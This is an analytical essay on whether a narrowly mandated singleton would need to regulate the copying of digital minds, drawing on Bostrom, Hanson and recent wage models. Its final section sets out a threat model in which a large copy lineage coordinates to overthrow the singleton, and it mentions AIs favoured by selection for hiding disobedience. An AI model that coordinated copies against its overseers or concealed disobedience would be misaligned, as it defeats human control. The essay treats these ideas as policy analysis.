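# Must a minimal singleton regulate the copying of digital minds?

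## What is a minimal singleton, and why would copying concern it?

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

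The concept is much wider than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no one in charge. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favor other followers. Once enough agents accept it, and can detect and punish cheating well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate all of society, the result is a singleton.

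All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which every party would gain if all held back but each would lose by holding back alone. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a scramble to colonise space that uses up the resources at stake. He also worries about one state or clique using a decisive technology against everyone else, and about evolutionary change that leads to a terrible outcome. Digital minds are relevant to the evolutionary worry.

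The definition leaves open how much a singleton would do with its power. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might be almost undetectable in daily life and act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security or a few other minimal tasks of government. He thinks people are mistaken to picture an enormous, meddling bureaucracy. A minimal singleton has a mandate covering only a few such tasks, and it leaves everything else to the people and institutions beneath it. "Minimal" describes this mandate more than the singleton's strength, since it must still be able to tax, redraw borders and put down a rebellion. It uses those powers only for its few tasks.

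A good reason to keep the mandate narrow is that a bad singleton would be harder to escape or correct than a bad state. When one state among many is badly governed, some of its citizens can leave, rival states may overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries supply a model for reform. These remedies all depend on other states, and a singleton has none outside it. Each added task therefore carries a risk, even if the task is worthwhile, and anyone who wants a singleton to decide which minds may reproduce ought to show that no lesser measure would be enough.

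### Three mandates

Three mandates cover most of what a narrow one could mean, and the answer about copying may differ between them.

- (a) Security only. The singleton prevents war and prevents its own overthrow, and does nothing else.
- (b) Security plus property and contracts. The singleton also stops theft and fraud and makes people keep their agreements. This is roughly the night-watchman state of political philosophy on a global scale.
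- (c) Either of these, plus the task of keeping competition from destroying what people value.

Mandate (c) needs the most explaining. The idea behind it comes from Bostrom (2004). *The Future of Human Evolution* describes futures in which the most competitive beings lack whatever makes life worth having. In one, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it more efficiently, until no conscious beings remain. In another, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because humour, love and play no longer help them compete. Bostrom claims that if undirected evolution leads to such outcomes, only a singleton could redirect it, because competition would weaken any smaller power that tried. He does not predict either outcome.

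(c) is a minimal mandate if one counts functions, but it may not be if one asks how much the inhabitants would notice. Bostrom writes that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that need not disrupt its inhabitants' lives very much. But the tools he lists for protecting valuable kinds of life range from guaranteeing property rights and providing subsidies to restricting what some kinds of being may own and forbidding the creation of others. A singleton with only one goal beyond security might still have to interfere in many lives to achieve it.

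### Digital minds and how they copy

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software and may have interests of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. It might be an AI system trained from scratch, or it might be an emulation, also called an upload, which models a particular human brain closely enough to reproduce that person's behaviour. Human emulations are still hypothetical, but the economist Robin Hanson described how to make one in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Researchers would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to predict how each unit changes as it interacts with others. They would then take apart a real brain, record each unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, because researchers would not need to understand how the whole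 brain thinks, just as a programmer can port a program without knowing why it works.

Hanson grants that some people will doubt that such a model feels anything. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. They add that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. If that is right, each extra copy matters morally even when it is indistinguishable from the last.

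Copying means starting another running instance of an existing digital mind. A machine reads the mind's state and writes it to new hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as they have different experiences. A stored backup is not a copy until someone runs it, and moving a mind between computers is not copying because the number of minds stays the same. All the copies descended from one original, including copies of copies, make up a lineage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, distinguishes a mind's "copy-descendants" from its "copy-siblings" within a lineage, since a mind might care about its descendants but not about copies that only share its ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, acknowledge that it is unclear whether a new copy is a new person or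 another instance of the old one. The economic analysis does not depend on the answer, because either way the copy needs hardware and can do a job.

A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes around 15 years to reach sexual maturity, whereas Bostrom estimates that a population of emulations could double in days or less. Thirty-three doublings turn one mind into about 8.6 billion, more than the number of living humans. That would take about a month at one doubling a day, or under eight months at one a week. Hardware would probably run out first, so the limit on population growth would be the supply of computers and whoever pays for them, not biology. Hanson expected the number of emulations to grow as fast as factories could make new brains and bodies, provided somebody funded the factories.

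Parents and schools must spend many years raising and training each new human worker. With a digital mind, the large expense comes only once, when the original is scanned or trained. After that, each copy costs only the hardware and energy it runs on, and Shulman and Bostrom think this will likely fall well below the cost of keeping a human brain and body alive. A copy starts as an adult with the skills the original had when it was copied, so a copy of a contract lawyer can start practising contract law the same day. A copy can be deleted just as quickly. Shulman describes an employer who saves an emulation at its most alert, starts a copy from that state whenever a short task comes up, and deletes it when the task is done. A rule about copying would have to cover such minds, which might exist in vast numbers and live for only an hour each.

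The exactness of digital copying may matter more than its speed. A child inherits a mixture of two people's genes and can grow up to disagree with both parents, whereas a copy starts with its original's political loyalties, willingness to work for little, and desire to make more copies. Copying can therefore make one unusual mind typical of a whole population. Bostrom and Shulman point out that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society has to either give up one person, one vote in its usual form or regulate the creation of minds.

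Some of this is already happening with AI, at least economically. In late 2026, a single trained model runs as many instances at once. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI serves around a billion users, and its computing power grew roughly seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports a run that produced findings in 32 minutes. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents add much more speed than intelligence. That may be so, but a copy can take a job without being more intelligent than its original. Whether any of these instances has interests of its own is unsettled. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, denies that AIs feel or suffer. He objects to the constitution Anthropic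 wrote for its model Claude, in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, holds that nobody can now dismiss the possibility of conscious AI. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think current networks are unlikely to be conscious and add that a swarm is a poor candidate for personhood even if there is experience in it. Better tests may not end the dispute because, as Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, any test result must be interpreted before it counts as evidence of experience.

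### What the singleton might have to do

Bostrom and Shulman say explicitly that somebody must regulate the reproduction of digital minds. One reason is to protect elections, and another is to protect the welfare state, since a universal basic income cannot last long if recipients can multiply at will. They also worry about the welfare of the copies, because a firm that makes them for profit need not care about them as a parent would. But a national government could in principle act on all these grounds within its own borders. To justify involving a singleton, one must also show that national rules would fail, or that the consequences of their failure are the singleton's concern.

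Suppose that copying drives incomes down to subsistence, the level that just pays for a mind's continued running. This would be a calamity for many, but a singleton with mandate (a) could allow it without failing at its task, so long as no war or coup followed.

Suppose that copying is cheap and fast, and that a singleton exists with one of the three mandates. (Bostrom thinks one will more likely than not form eventually, but the argument here does not depend on that.) The question is whether the singleton can carry out its mandate without limiting how many digital minds exist or who may make them. A quota, licence, ban or tax on each new copy would count as a limit, but a law against theft would not, even though it also affects how many minds people can afford to run. A limit on copying could be excellent policy and still be unnecessary, if another measure within the mandate would achieve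 the same result.

There are three candidate answers:

1. The singleton must limit copying itself, with rules that apply to each act of copying wherever it takes place.
2. It need only set a global ceiling or guarantee certain conditions, and can leave the rest to local institutions.
3. It need do nothing about copying.

The middle answer includes many possible arrangements. A global ceiling is a limit for the singleton's whole domain, either on the total population or on the resources that go into running minds. These limits can have different effects because a mind that runs twice as fast needs nearly twice the hardware, so one very fast mind may use as much as many slow ones. A guaranteed condition might be that nobody may create a mind without the means to support it. The local institutions could be states, firms or lineages. Hanson suggests that some families of copies would decide centrally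 how many copies to make, to keep up the price of their labour. Such a family would limit copying without any government's help.

People could reach the last answer for different reasons. They might think secure property and local choice would keep copying within bounds without the singleton's help. They might think copying would do great damage of a kind the mandate does not cover, in which case the singleton has no duty to act and the mandate is at fault. Or they might prefer to wait. Bostrom notes that a singleton can tolerate experiments because it keeps the power to intervene later. But if the population doubles in days, billions of new minds could exist before the singleton intervenes, each perhaps with a claim to go on existing.

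## Does cheap copying drive incomes down to subsistence?

Thomas Malthus, an English economist who died in 1834, argued that higher wages would not last because workers who earned more would raise more children, and the extra workers would push wages back down. More generally, in Malthusian competition, population grows until income per mind falls to subsistence. Malthus was wrong about the next two centuries of human history, but he may still be right about digital minds. Hanson's argument for this starts with one worker considering whether to make one copy.

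### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an upload who practises contract law and has no view on whether more minds like her should exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, the original will keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy will start from scratch. She might agree if the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can earn a contract lawyer's wage straight away, so she only has to ask whether that wage, plus interest on any money the copy starts with, covers some minimum standard of living.

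The copy may not need any starting money. If the wage is well above the minimum, a lender can pay for the hardware, and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. The copy will compete with the original for work, so in Hanson's account the original weighs that loss against the pleasure of the copy's company and settles on an expected income above which she will make copies. While the market pays more than that, she keeps making copies, and so do her copies, because they reason as she does.

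Hanson's argument requires only a few lawyers willing to copy themselves, as long as there are enough of them that they can't conspire to keep wages up. The wage then falls close to the lowest that any one of them will accept. This happens even if most lawyers find the idea repugnant and refuse. Many of those who refuse lose their jobs to copies of a single colleague, even though the total number of lawyers has gone up.

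Other trades follow once their wages are high enough to repay the cost of learning the job. Hanson expects several obstacles to slow this. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, which takes time. Early uploads may lack good bodies, so janitors should be safe for longer than programmers. A million copies of one mind may also be less creative than a million different people, though a contract lawyer's clients might like the uniformity. These obstacles may also keep wages in a few trades above subsistence.

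In this scenario, nobody wants descendants for their own sake, and the copies need not have their freedom. Hanson notes in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* that investors can recover their money from machine workers who repay debts or from machines they own outright. An owner would keep making copies as long as one more copy earned more than it cost to run, whatever the copy thought about it.

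### A worked example

Suppose N minds and R units of other resources (land, energy, factories) together produce √(N·R) units of output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more mind, which here is ½√(R/N). The wage falls as minds multiply because each has fewer resources to work with. For illustration, suppose R is 100 and keeping one mind running takes 0.1 units of output.

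Twenty-five minds each earn a wage of 1, ten times the subsistence level of 0.1. Another copy can cover its own subsistence as long as the wage is above that level, so copying continues until there are 2,500 minds and the wage has fallen to 0.1. This hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, or just under seven weeks at one doubling a week.

| Minds | Resources | Wage per mind | Total output | Resource owners' rents |
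|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 625 | 100 | 0.2 | 250 | 125 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 0.1 | 500 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 |

Total output rises tenfold. With this formula, half of output always goes to wages and half to the owners of the resources, so total wages and total rents also rise tenfold. If the owners have not multiplied, each is ten times better off. But a hundred times as many minds share the wages, so each earns a tenth as much as before. Hanson's 1994 essay describes the same pattern, in which wages per head fall while total wealth grows.

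Finding more resources raises incomes above subsistence only briefly. When R doubles to 200, the wage jumps to 0.14, and copying resumes until there are 5,000 minds, each earning 0.1. Cheaper hardware doesn't keep incomes above subsistence either. Copying stops when N = R/(4s²), where s is the cost of running a mind. If that cost halves to 0.05, the original 100 units of resources will support 10,000 minds, each earning just enough to cover the 0.05 it costs to run.

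Better technology can raise the wage, but it has to keep up with the copying. Each doubling of the population cuts the wage by about 29 per cent, so productivity must rise by about 41 per cent to offset this.

In Hanson's growth model, wages eventually fall even though cheap workers make the economy grow extremely fast. The model assumes that machine intelligences can do any human job and that their hardware gets cheaper at a steady rate. While the machines are too expensive to be worth building, human wages rise with output per person, as in recent history. Once they are worth building, investors put money into machine workers until these earn the same return as any other computer. From then on, wages fall with the price of computers.

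Hanson chooses conservative figures, including computer prices that halve every two years. World output then doubles every 18 months, instead of every 16 years as it would without the machines, but wages still halve every two years. For wages to fall while output grows, the number of machine workers must grow faster than output, and on Hanson's figures it doubles about every ten months. Wages can therefore fall even when the economy grows ten times faster than today, and in this model the extra workers help produce that growth. The one exception Hanson finds is that human wages can keep rising with the economy if customers will pay for service by a real human, though this preference does not help machine workers.

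### Recent models of replicable labour

Economists writing in 2025 and 2026 have mostly asked what AI will do to human wages. Their models can also be used to work out what a copy would earn.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do all human work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Each task takes either some human labour or a certain amount of computing power. Eventually computers do all the work on which growth depends, though people may still work beside them. The wage in such a job then settles at the price of the computing power that the worker saves. Labour's share of total income goes to zero because computing power keeps growing and the human workforce does not. If computing power is plentiful when computers can first do the last of a worker's tasks, the wage drops to its new level at once. *The Economic Benefits and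 Costs of AI* (2026) similarly finds that during the transition, while firms use both AI and the workers it can replace, those workers earn the price of the AI.

In Restrepo's model, total human wages are at least as high as they were before AI could do everything, so Restrepo does not conclude that people will be poor. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without such AI and produced things in the old way. They would earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than what they could earn outside the zone, in a competitive economy they would already have moved.

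This is compatible with Hanson's view because a human and a digital mind in the same job have different expenses. Only the digital mind needs computing power to stay alive, and if it is no more efficient than its competitors, its whole wage goes on that computing power. It lives at subsistence even if the same wage could buy many houses or meals. A mind that did the job with less computing power would keep the difference only until it had been copied enough to lower the price of the work. Human wages could therefore be higher than ever in an economy where every copy earns only its running costs.

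Restrepo's reassurance about human wages rests on a proof that no longer works if production also needs some other finite resource, because people in the AI-free zone would have to bid for it against everyone outside. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) adds land as a third input alongside labour and capital. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task.) Duplicating the whole Earth, with its land, machines and workers, would double output and leave wages the same. But investment cannot produce more land, so doubling only the workers and machines yields less than double the output, and wages fall. They can fall until they just cover the running costs of an AI, which may be less than the cost of a human's food.

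Barnett thinks innovation could hold wages up for many years, even after AGI is in wide use, but it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. He also rejects the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, because that ensures they gain from trade but not that they earn enough to eat.

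The scarce input matters, but some papers conclude that wages fall without including one. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) concludes that human wages go to zero as AI capital grows without limit. But its wage formula contains AI capital raised to the power 1 − ρ, where ρ measures how easily one input can replace another. For any ρ in the usual range, up to 1, that term grows or stays constant, so the wage does not fall. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) similarly concludes that the human wage goes to zero as firms stop hiring humans, but in its formula the wage rises as human workers become scarcer. The same paper soundly shows that the wage of AI labour falls as AI labour multiplies while capital stays fixed, which is also the structure of the worked example above.

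Human wages may also be better protected than in these models. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that perception and movement, which people find easy, can take enormous amounts of computing power. Essential physical jobs could then stay with humans for a long time, or permanently if the supply of computing power is bounded. This would not protect the wages of digital minds whose work takes little computing power.

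None of this has happened yet on a large scale. In the most extreme scenario for 2030 in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while total output is 32 per cent higher. Those wages are still far above subsistence, but output and the wages of replaceable workers move in opposite directions.

### Could expansion into space keep up?

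A civilisation could gain more resources by expanding, but Bostrom points out in a footnote that physics limits how fast. The fastest possible expansion is in all directions at the speed of light. The civilisation's territory would then be a sphere whose volume, and with it the total stock of resources, grows with the cube of time.

Resources that grow with the cube of time increase quickly at first, but their growth rate keeps falling. After t years it is 3/t a year, which is 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years, slower than the human population grows today. Exponential copying has a constant growth rate. Between year 100 and year 200, resources multiply by eight, enough for three doublings of the population. Minds that doubled every ten years would double ten times in that century, increasing their number about a thousandfold. Expanding into space delays the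 fall in income per mind and makes the eventual population far larger.

### How selection changes what minds want

If everyone's values are fixed, as the wage argument assumes, wages stop falling at the lowest wage that willing copiers accept, which may be well above subsistence. Hanson calls this a values limit, and he grants that few people who would make productive uploads today would work for only their running costs. But he doesn't expect the limit to hold, because of a separate argument about selection.

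Suppose some minds are more willing to copy themselves than others, and their copies share this willingness. In a population of a million, one mind starts a lineage that doubles every month, while the others never copy. If the lineage can pay for its hardware, it makes up about half the population after 20 months and more than 99 per cent after 27. The typical mind is then one that wants copies and will accept the income at which it can make them, even though no mind has changed its view of copying.

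This argument does not depend on wages. A lineage that lived entirely on rent from land would also have less per mind with each round of copying. Keeping wages up, for instance with a subsidy, would not by itself stop selection, and might even speed it up by giving the keenest copiers more to spend.

Copies cost money, though, which changes what selection favours. Hanson expects lineages that copy themselves wildly, just because they like having many copies, to grow fast at first and then lose out as they run short of money. He expects lineages that get the highest return on everything they buy, including copies, skills and leisure, to do best in the long run. So he does not predict that minds will be as poor as possible. Holidays would survive if they made workers more productive, but probably not if they were merely pleasant. He also expects selection to favour minds who don't much fear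 deletion, and who see losing a copy as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk.

Lenders could speed this up. The borrowers most likely to repay are capable people who will work for very little and adapt to almost anything. If lenders look for such people from the start, the population can shift toward them within a few rounds of copying, much sooner than it would through blind selection.

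### Why are humans not already at subsistence?

Both arguments may seem to prove too much, because they would also apply to humans. People differ in how many children they want and pass on some of these differences, yet the world has become much richer since Malthus.

Bostrom's explanation is that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning our desires do not fit our present surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks. Hardly anybody does, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, and with birth control these no longer lead to large families. If technology and society stayed as they are long enough, people would probably evolve a direct wish for offspring or a strong dislike of contraception. The Hutterites, a religious group who reject birth control, have averaged about nine children per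 woman. But there have been only about a dozen generations in the last few centuries, as Hanson notes, and evolution needs many more. Meanwhile, according to Bostrom (2009), the economy grew by an average of about 3 per cent a year over three decades, while the population grew by just over 1 per cent.

On this account, humans have stayed prosperous because they don't try to have as many children as they could, and couldn't have them very quickly if they did. Digital minds would lack the second limit from the start, and selection could remove the first. We would therefore expect to see modern prosperity even if Malthus were right about minds that copy. That prosperity isn't evidence that he was right either, since nobody has yet observed the reproductive desires of a whole human population return to equilibrium.

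*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay by a historian of Rome, raises a different objection. It accepts the logic of the Malthusian trap but denies that its premises fit most of history. Malthus generalised from the start of the demographic transition, when death rates have fallen but birth rates have not. Each society that has gone through this stage has so far done so only once. World population appears to have grown more or less continuously since farming began, at most about 20,000 years ago, without reaching a stable ceiling. Pre-industrial populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually intervened before they reached their limit. Malthusian effects do appear, most clearly in European wages, which were low before the Black Death and higher after it. But these effects would dominate only over a period so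 long that, the essay argues, it hardly matters.

Copying digital minds could push wages down to subsistence much faster than human population growth could. In the worked example, the wage fell from ten times subsistence to subsistence when the population grew a hundredfold. A human population growing at 1 per cent a year would take about 460 years to grow that much, long enough for a plague or an agricultural revolution to interrupt the fall in wages. If the number of digital minds doubled every week, it would take less than seven weeks.

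Hardware would slow the copying of digital minds, at least at first. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the number of minds grew at that rate, a hundredfold increase would take nearly four years. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster than raw computing power. At that pace, the same increase would take three years. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) estimates that chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models, or billions based on cheaper ones. It identifies high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in making those chips. In the near future, then, a hundredfold increase would realistically take years rather than days,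 though that is still very fast by historical standards.

This deals with only part of the historian's case. The essay's claim is about whether population grows faster than new opportunities, and digital minds could speed up the growth of both by doing research. Barnett's optimism about the next few years rests on this. To keep the wage steady in the worked example while the population grew 3.3-fold a year, productivity would have to rise by about 82 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary, but so would having hundreds of millions of artificial researchers, and how much they would achieve is uncertain. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could hold back even millions of them.

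The essay also argues that two societies with the same food per person can offer very different lives if only one has aqueducts and tiled roofs. Fast copying doesn't affect this point. Whether life at subsistence would be bad is a separate question, particularly since virtual comforts may cost almost nothing.

### Willingness, credit, work and permission

Minds willing to be copied seem easy to find. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one commenter observes that some egoists would agree to copying on almost any terms, because they would not regard the copy as themselves. Replying to a related worry, Hanson says that little selection is necessary if a large fraction of people would accept low-paid copies. And where a company owns the mind, its consent may not matter in practice. The premise would fail only if nearly every capable mind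 refused and no owner could override them, which is hard to believe when human volunteers could come from a population of billions.

Credit is less certain, because a lender has to trust that the copy will repay. Hanson suggests lending to a whole lineage, or refusing to lend to any copy whose relatives have deliberately defaulted. The law would have to permit such terms. Even if it did not, minds could save up for copies while wages were high, and a copy that rented its hardware by the hour would hardly need a loan. Poor credit would therefore slow the fall in wages, especially towards the end, when minds have little left to save, but it would not set a new floor for wages.

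The weakest assumption may be that digital minds will go on earning wages at all. They could run out of useful things to do, but at present demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). This would not necessarily make a digital worker rich, since whoever owned the scarce hardware could charge more for it. The greater danger for any particular mind is a better competitor. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. An emulation that broke even this year might next year face a rival that did the same work for a thirteenth of the price. The emulation's wage would then be below its own subsistence, and it would need savings or charity to go on running. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push towards the frequent erasure of obsolete minds for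 this reason. Subsistence is a floor for the population as a whole, because unprofitable minds stop running, but an individual mind's income can fall below it.

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's upload scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia." Hanson objected, and the two debated in 2006. Hughes called for redistribution and for regulation to slow the change. Hanson answered that he was forecasting this outcome, not recommending it, and that the only way to keep upload wages far above the cost of making uploads would be to prevent the vast majority of them from existing.

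In the worked example, keeping the wage at 0.5, half its original level, would require somebody to stop the population at 100 when it would otherwise reach 2,500, so 96 per cent of the minds would never run. Even keeping the wage at twice subsistence would require stopping the population at 625, a quarter of the unregulated number.

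## Which effects of copying fall within a narrow mandate?

A singleton's authority to regulate copying depends on the effects of the copying and on whether the mandate covers (a) security alone, (b) security plus property and contracts, or (c) either of these plus keeping competition from destroying what people value. The singleton could lack authority to respond even if its population multiplied and grew poorer. Four possible effects seem serious enough to consider: poverty, the loss of traits that people value, the rise of a lineage strong enough to overthrow the singleton, and the creation of miserable minds.

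### Poverty

Low wages fall outside mandate (a) unless they lead to violence, and they break no property rule. A contract lawyer whose copies undercut her loses income, but nobody has taken anything she owned, and her clients gain from the lower price. Under mandate (b), the singleton would protect the copies' right to undercut her.

Hanson thinks poor uploads are unlikely to revolt if they are well integrated with everyone else. Many groups could seize power if they coordinated. Short people, for example, could in theory kill the tall, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because nobody knows which group would be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. Hanson therefore wants uploads to live, work, lend and trade among ordinary humans, and he warns against treating them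 as property or taxing them especially heavily. If he is right, a singleton concerned only with security might do best to leave copying alone, because a heavy tax on copies could itself cause a revolt.

Under mandate (c), poverty matters because of how it affects people's lives. Minds at subsistence could still have friends, jokes and virtual gardens if these cost almost nothing, but competition might remove those too.

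### The loss of what people value

Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario begins with a few people who upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect parts from different people. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, which creates pressure to standardise, and some modules specialise in translating between standards. An upload who needs arithmetic only for her accounts can rent a module to do it. Next she rents a professional language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans her goals and runs her affairs better than she could. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and over time they lose out to those who rent.

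The result may be a rich and technically brilliant civilisation in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares its larger structures to corporations and states, which we value only for what they do for the people in them. He compares its smaller parts to a piece of brain that a surgeon can remove without wronging it. If there are no conscious beings at any level, nobody benefits from the wealth. Bostrom objects to this outcome because the machines would not be conscious, not because they would replace humans.

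Bostrom allows that human-like minds might turn out to be the most efficient, perhaps because a mathematical module works well only with the language module tailored to it. But he sees no reason to count on this. The human brain evolved under limits that do not apply to software, since it cannot copy its own parts or send large amounts of data directly to another brain.

In his other scenario, "all work and no fun", minds remain conscious but lose everything they enjoy for its own sake, including humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, philosophy and friendship. People enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help in future. Unbroken, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output might pay better. A mind that spends time dancing would then earn less, and have fewer copies, than one that does not.

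Play might survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail is a sign of fitness because a weak peacock could not sustain one, and a good joke might likewise be a sign of a good mind. Bostrom gives several reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copies do not need. Professional lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolexes, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have even less use for display. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

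Bostrom calls minds *eudaemonic agents* if they keep both their consciousness and their interest in such activities. They could lose to their competitors by running out of resources and dying out. They could also keep their numbers while their share of the world's population and wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom counts even this as a disaster, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to better lives.

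Mandate (c) plainly covers both scenarios, but it does not by itself require the singleton to limit copying. The danger lies in which minds prosper, and Bostrom thinks many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless or even useful. Robots that owned property but felt nothing, for example, might increase the resources available to everyone else. A population cap also might not prevent either scenario. If the singleton allowed a million minds and auctioned a permit for each place, minds that never play could outbid minds that take a tenth of their time off, and would eventually hold all the permits.

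The singleton should be able to largely prevent random mutation from producing non-eudaemonic minds, because a machine can compare each copy with its original before running it. But minds also change when they learn, enhance themselves or combine modules in new ways, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict all the results without freezing society. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to have more copies, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

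He would rather change the incentives, by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. The tax would apply to any mind that rents modules, even one that never copies itself, so it is not a limit on copying. The subsidy is harder to separate from copying because, like a basic income, it could not last if the recipients multiplied freely. A singleton with mandate (c) might therefore have to limit copying among the minds it was trying to protect.

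The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a response to Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, that even a society that had escaped scarcity could slide back into competition. In a plastic utopia, technology immediately gives people virtually anything they want. Natural selection could still operate there, because it needs only lineages that reproduce at different rates because of traits they pass on. The first AI system that can replicate itself and hold its descendants to a stable design will start such a lineage. If its members multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially, and every other mind will have to compete with them for energy and space, whether or not it cares about reproduction.

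Schwitzgebel does not conclude that such a world would be bad. Selection can reward cooperation, artistic taste and even benevolence. Rivalry would also at least give minds something to strive for, which the inhabitants of a plastic utopia might lack. So his argument supports Bostrom's claim that competition could return, but not the claim that it would leave nothing worth having. Some of his optimism depends on sexual selection, which Bostrom expects to disappear.

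Schwitzgebel thinks a future without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single exponentially growing lineage is enough to restart it. A singleton could stop such a lineage, but it would have to monitor copying indefinitely and act early. The lineage in the earlier example, which doubled every month, was only about a thousandth of the population ten months before it reached half.

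### A lineage strong enough to take over

A singleton with only mandate (a) could ignore everything in the last few paragraphs, but not a threat to its own rule. Bostrom argues that this threat alone would lead it to steer evolution. He imagines a war over resources in which alliances shift until minds find a way to prove that they are permanently committed to one side, perhaps by submitting to a scan. The winning alliance could then hold together for good, which would in effect make it a singleton. To be sure of lasting, it would also have to regulate its domestic affairs to prevent any challenge to its constitution. Bostrom presumes this would mean changing which kinds of mind prosper, for instance with separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds.

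Applied to copying, the argument seems to go like this:

1. A singleton must prevent threats to its own supremacy.
2. If nobody regulates copying, the lineages that multiply most successfully end up with most of the population and much of the wealth.
3. Nothing guarantees that these lineages will support the constitution.
4. A lineage with enough members and wealth can overturn a constitution it does not support.
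5. So the singleton must influence which lineages multiply.

If this is sound, copying is the singleton's business under every mandate, because every mandate includes security.

Selection might even favour disloyalty. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) raises the possibility that AIs with no obligation to respect human life and property would outcompete AIs that wanted to protect humanity. That is plausible if breaking the rules gives an advantage, but under a singleton that reliably catches thieves and rebels, selection should favour lineages that obey, along with any that are very good at hiding their disobedience.

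Hanson's point about short people is less reassuring when applied to copies. Short people have little in common except their height, and a short rebel cannot be sure where the killing would stop. A billion copies of one mind may share the same loyalties and understand one another's thinking very well, and they are clearly distinct from everyone else. They could coordinate a revolt much more easily than most groups in history, especially if they lived and worked mainly with each other.

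The fourth step is easier to dispute, because a large lineage may not be well armed. The singleton might let minds copy themselves as often as they could afford while keeping all serious weapons for itself. Bostrom's explanation of how a singleton might last forever mentions surveillance, mind control and other security technologies, none of which requires a small population.

The number of guards can keep up with exponential copying, because guards can be copied too and copying lowers their wage. In the earlier example, 25 minds become 2,500 while the wage falls from 1 to 0.1. If the singleton spends a tenth of all output on guards, it starts with 5 units, enough to hire five guards, or one for every five minds. It ends with 50 units, enough to hire 500 guards, which is the same ratio. (This ignores the output lost when guards leave other jobs.) On these assumptions, copying does not weaken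 the singleton relative to its population.

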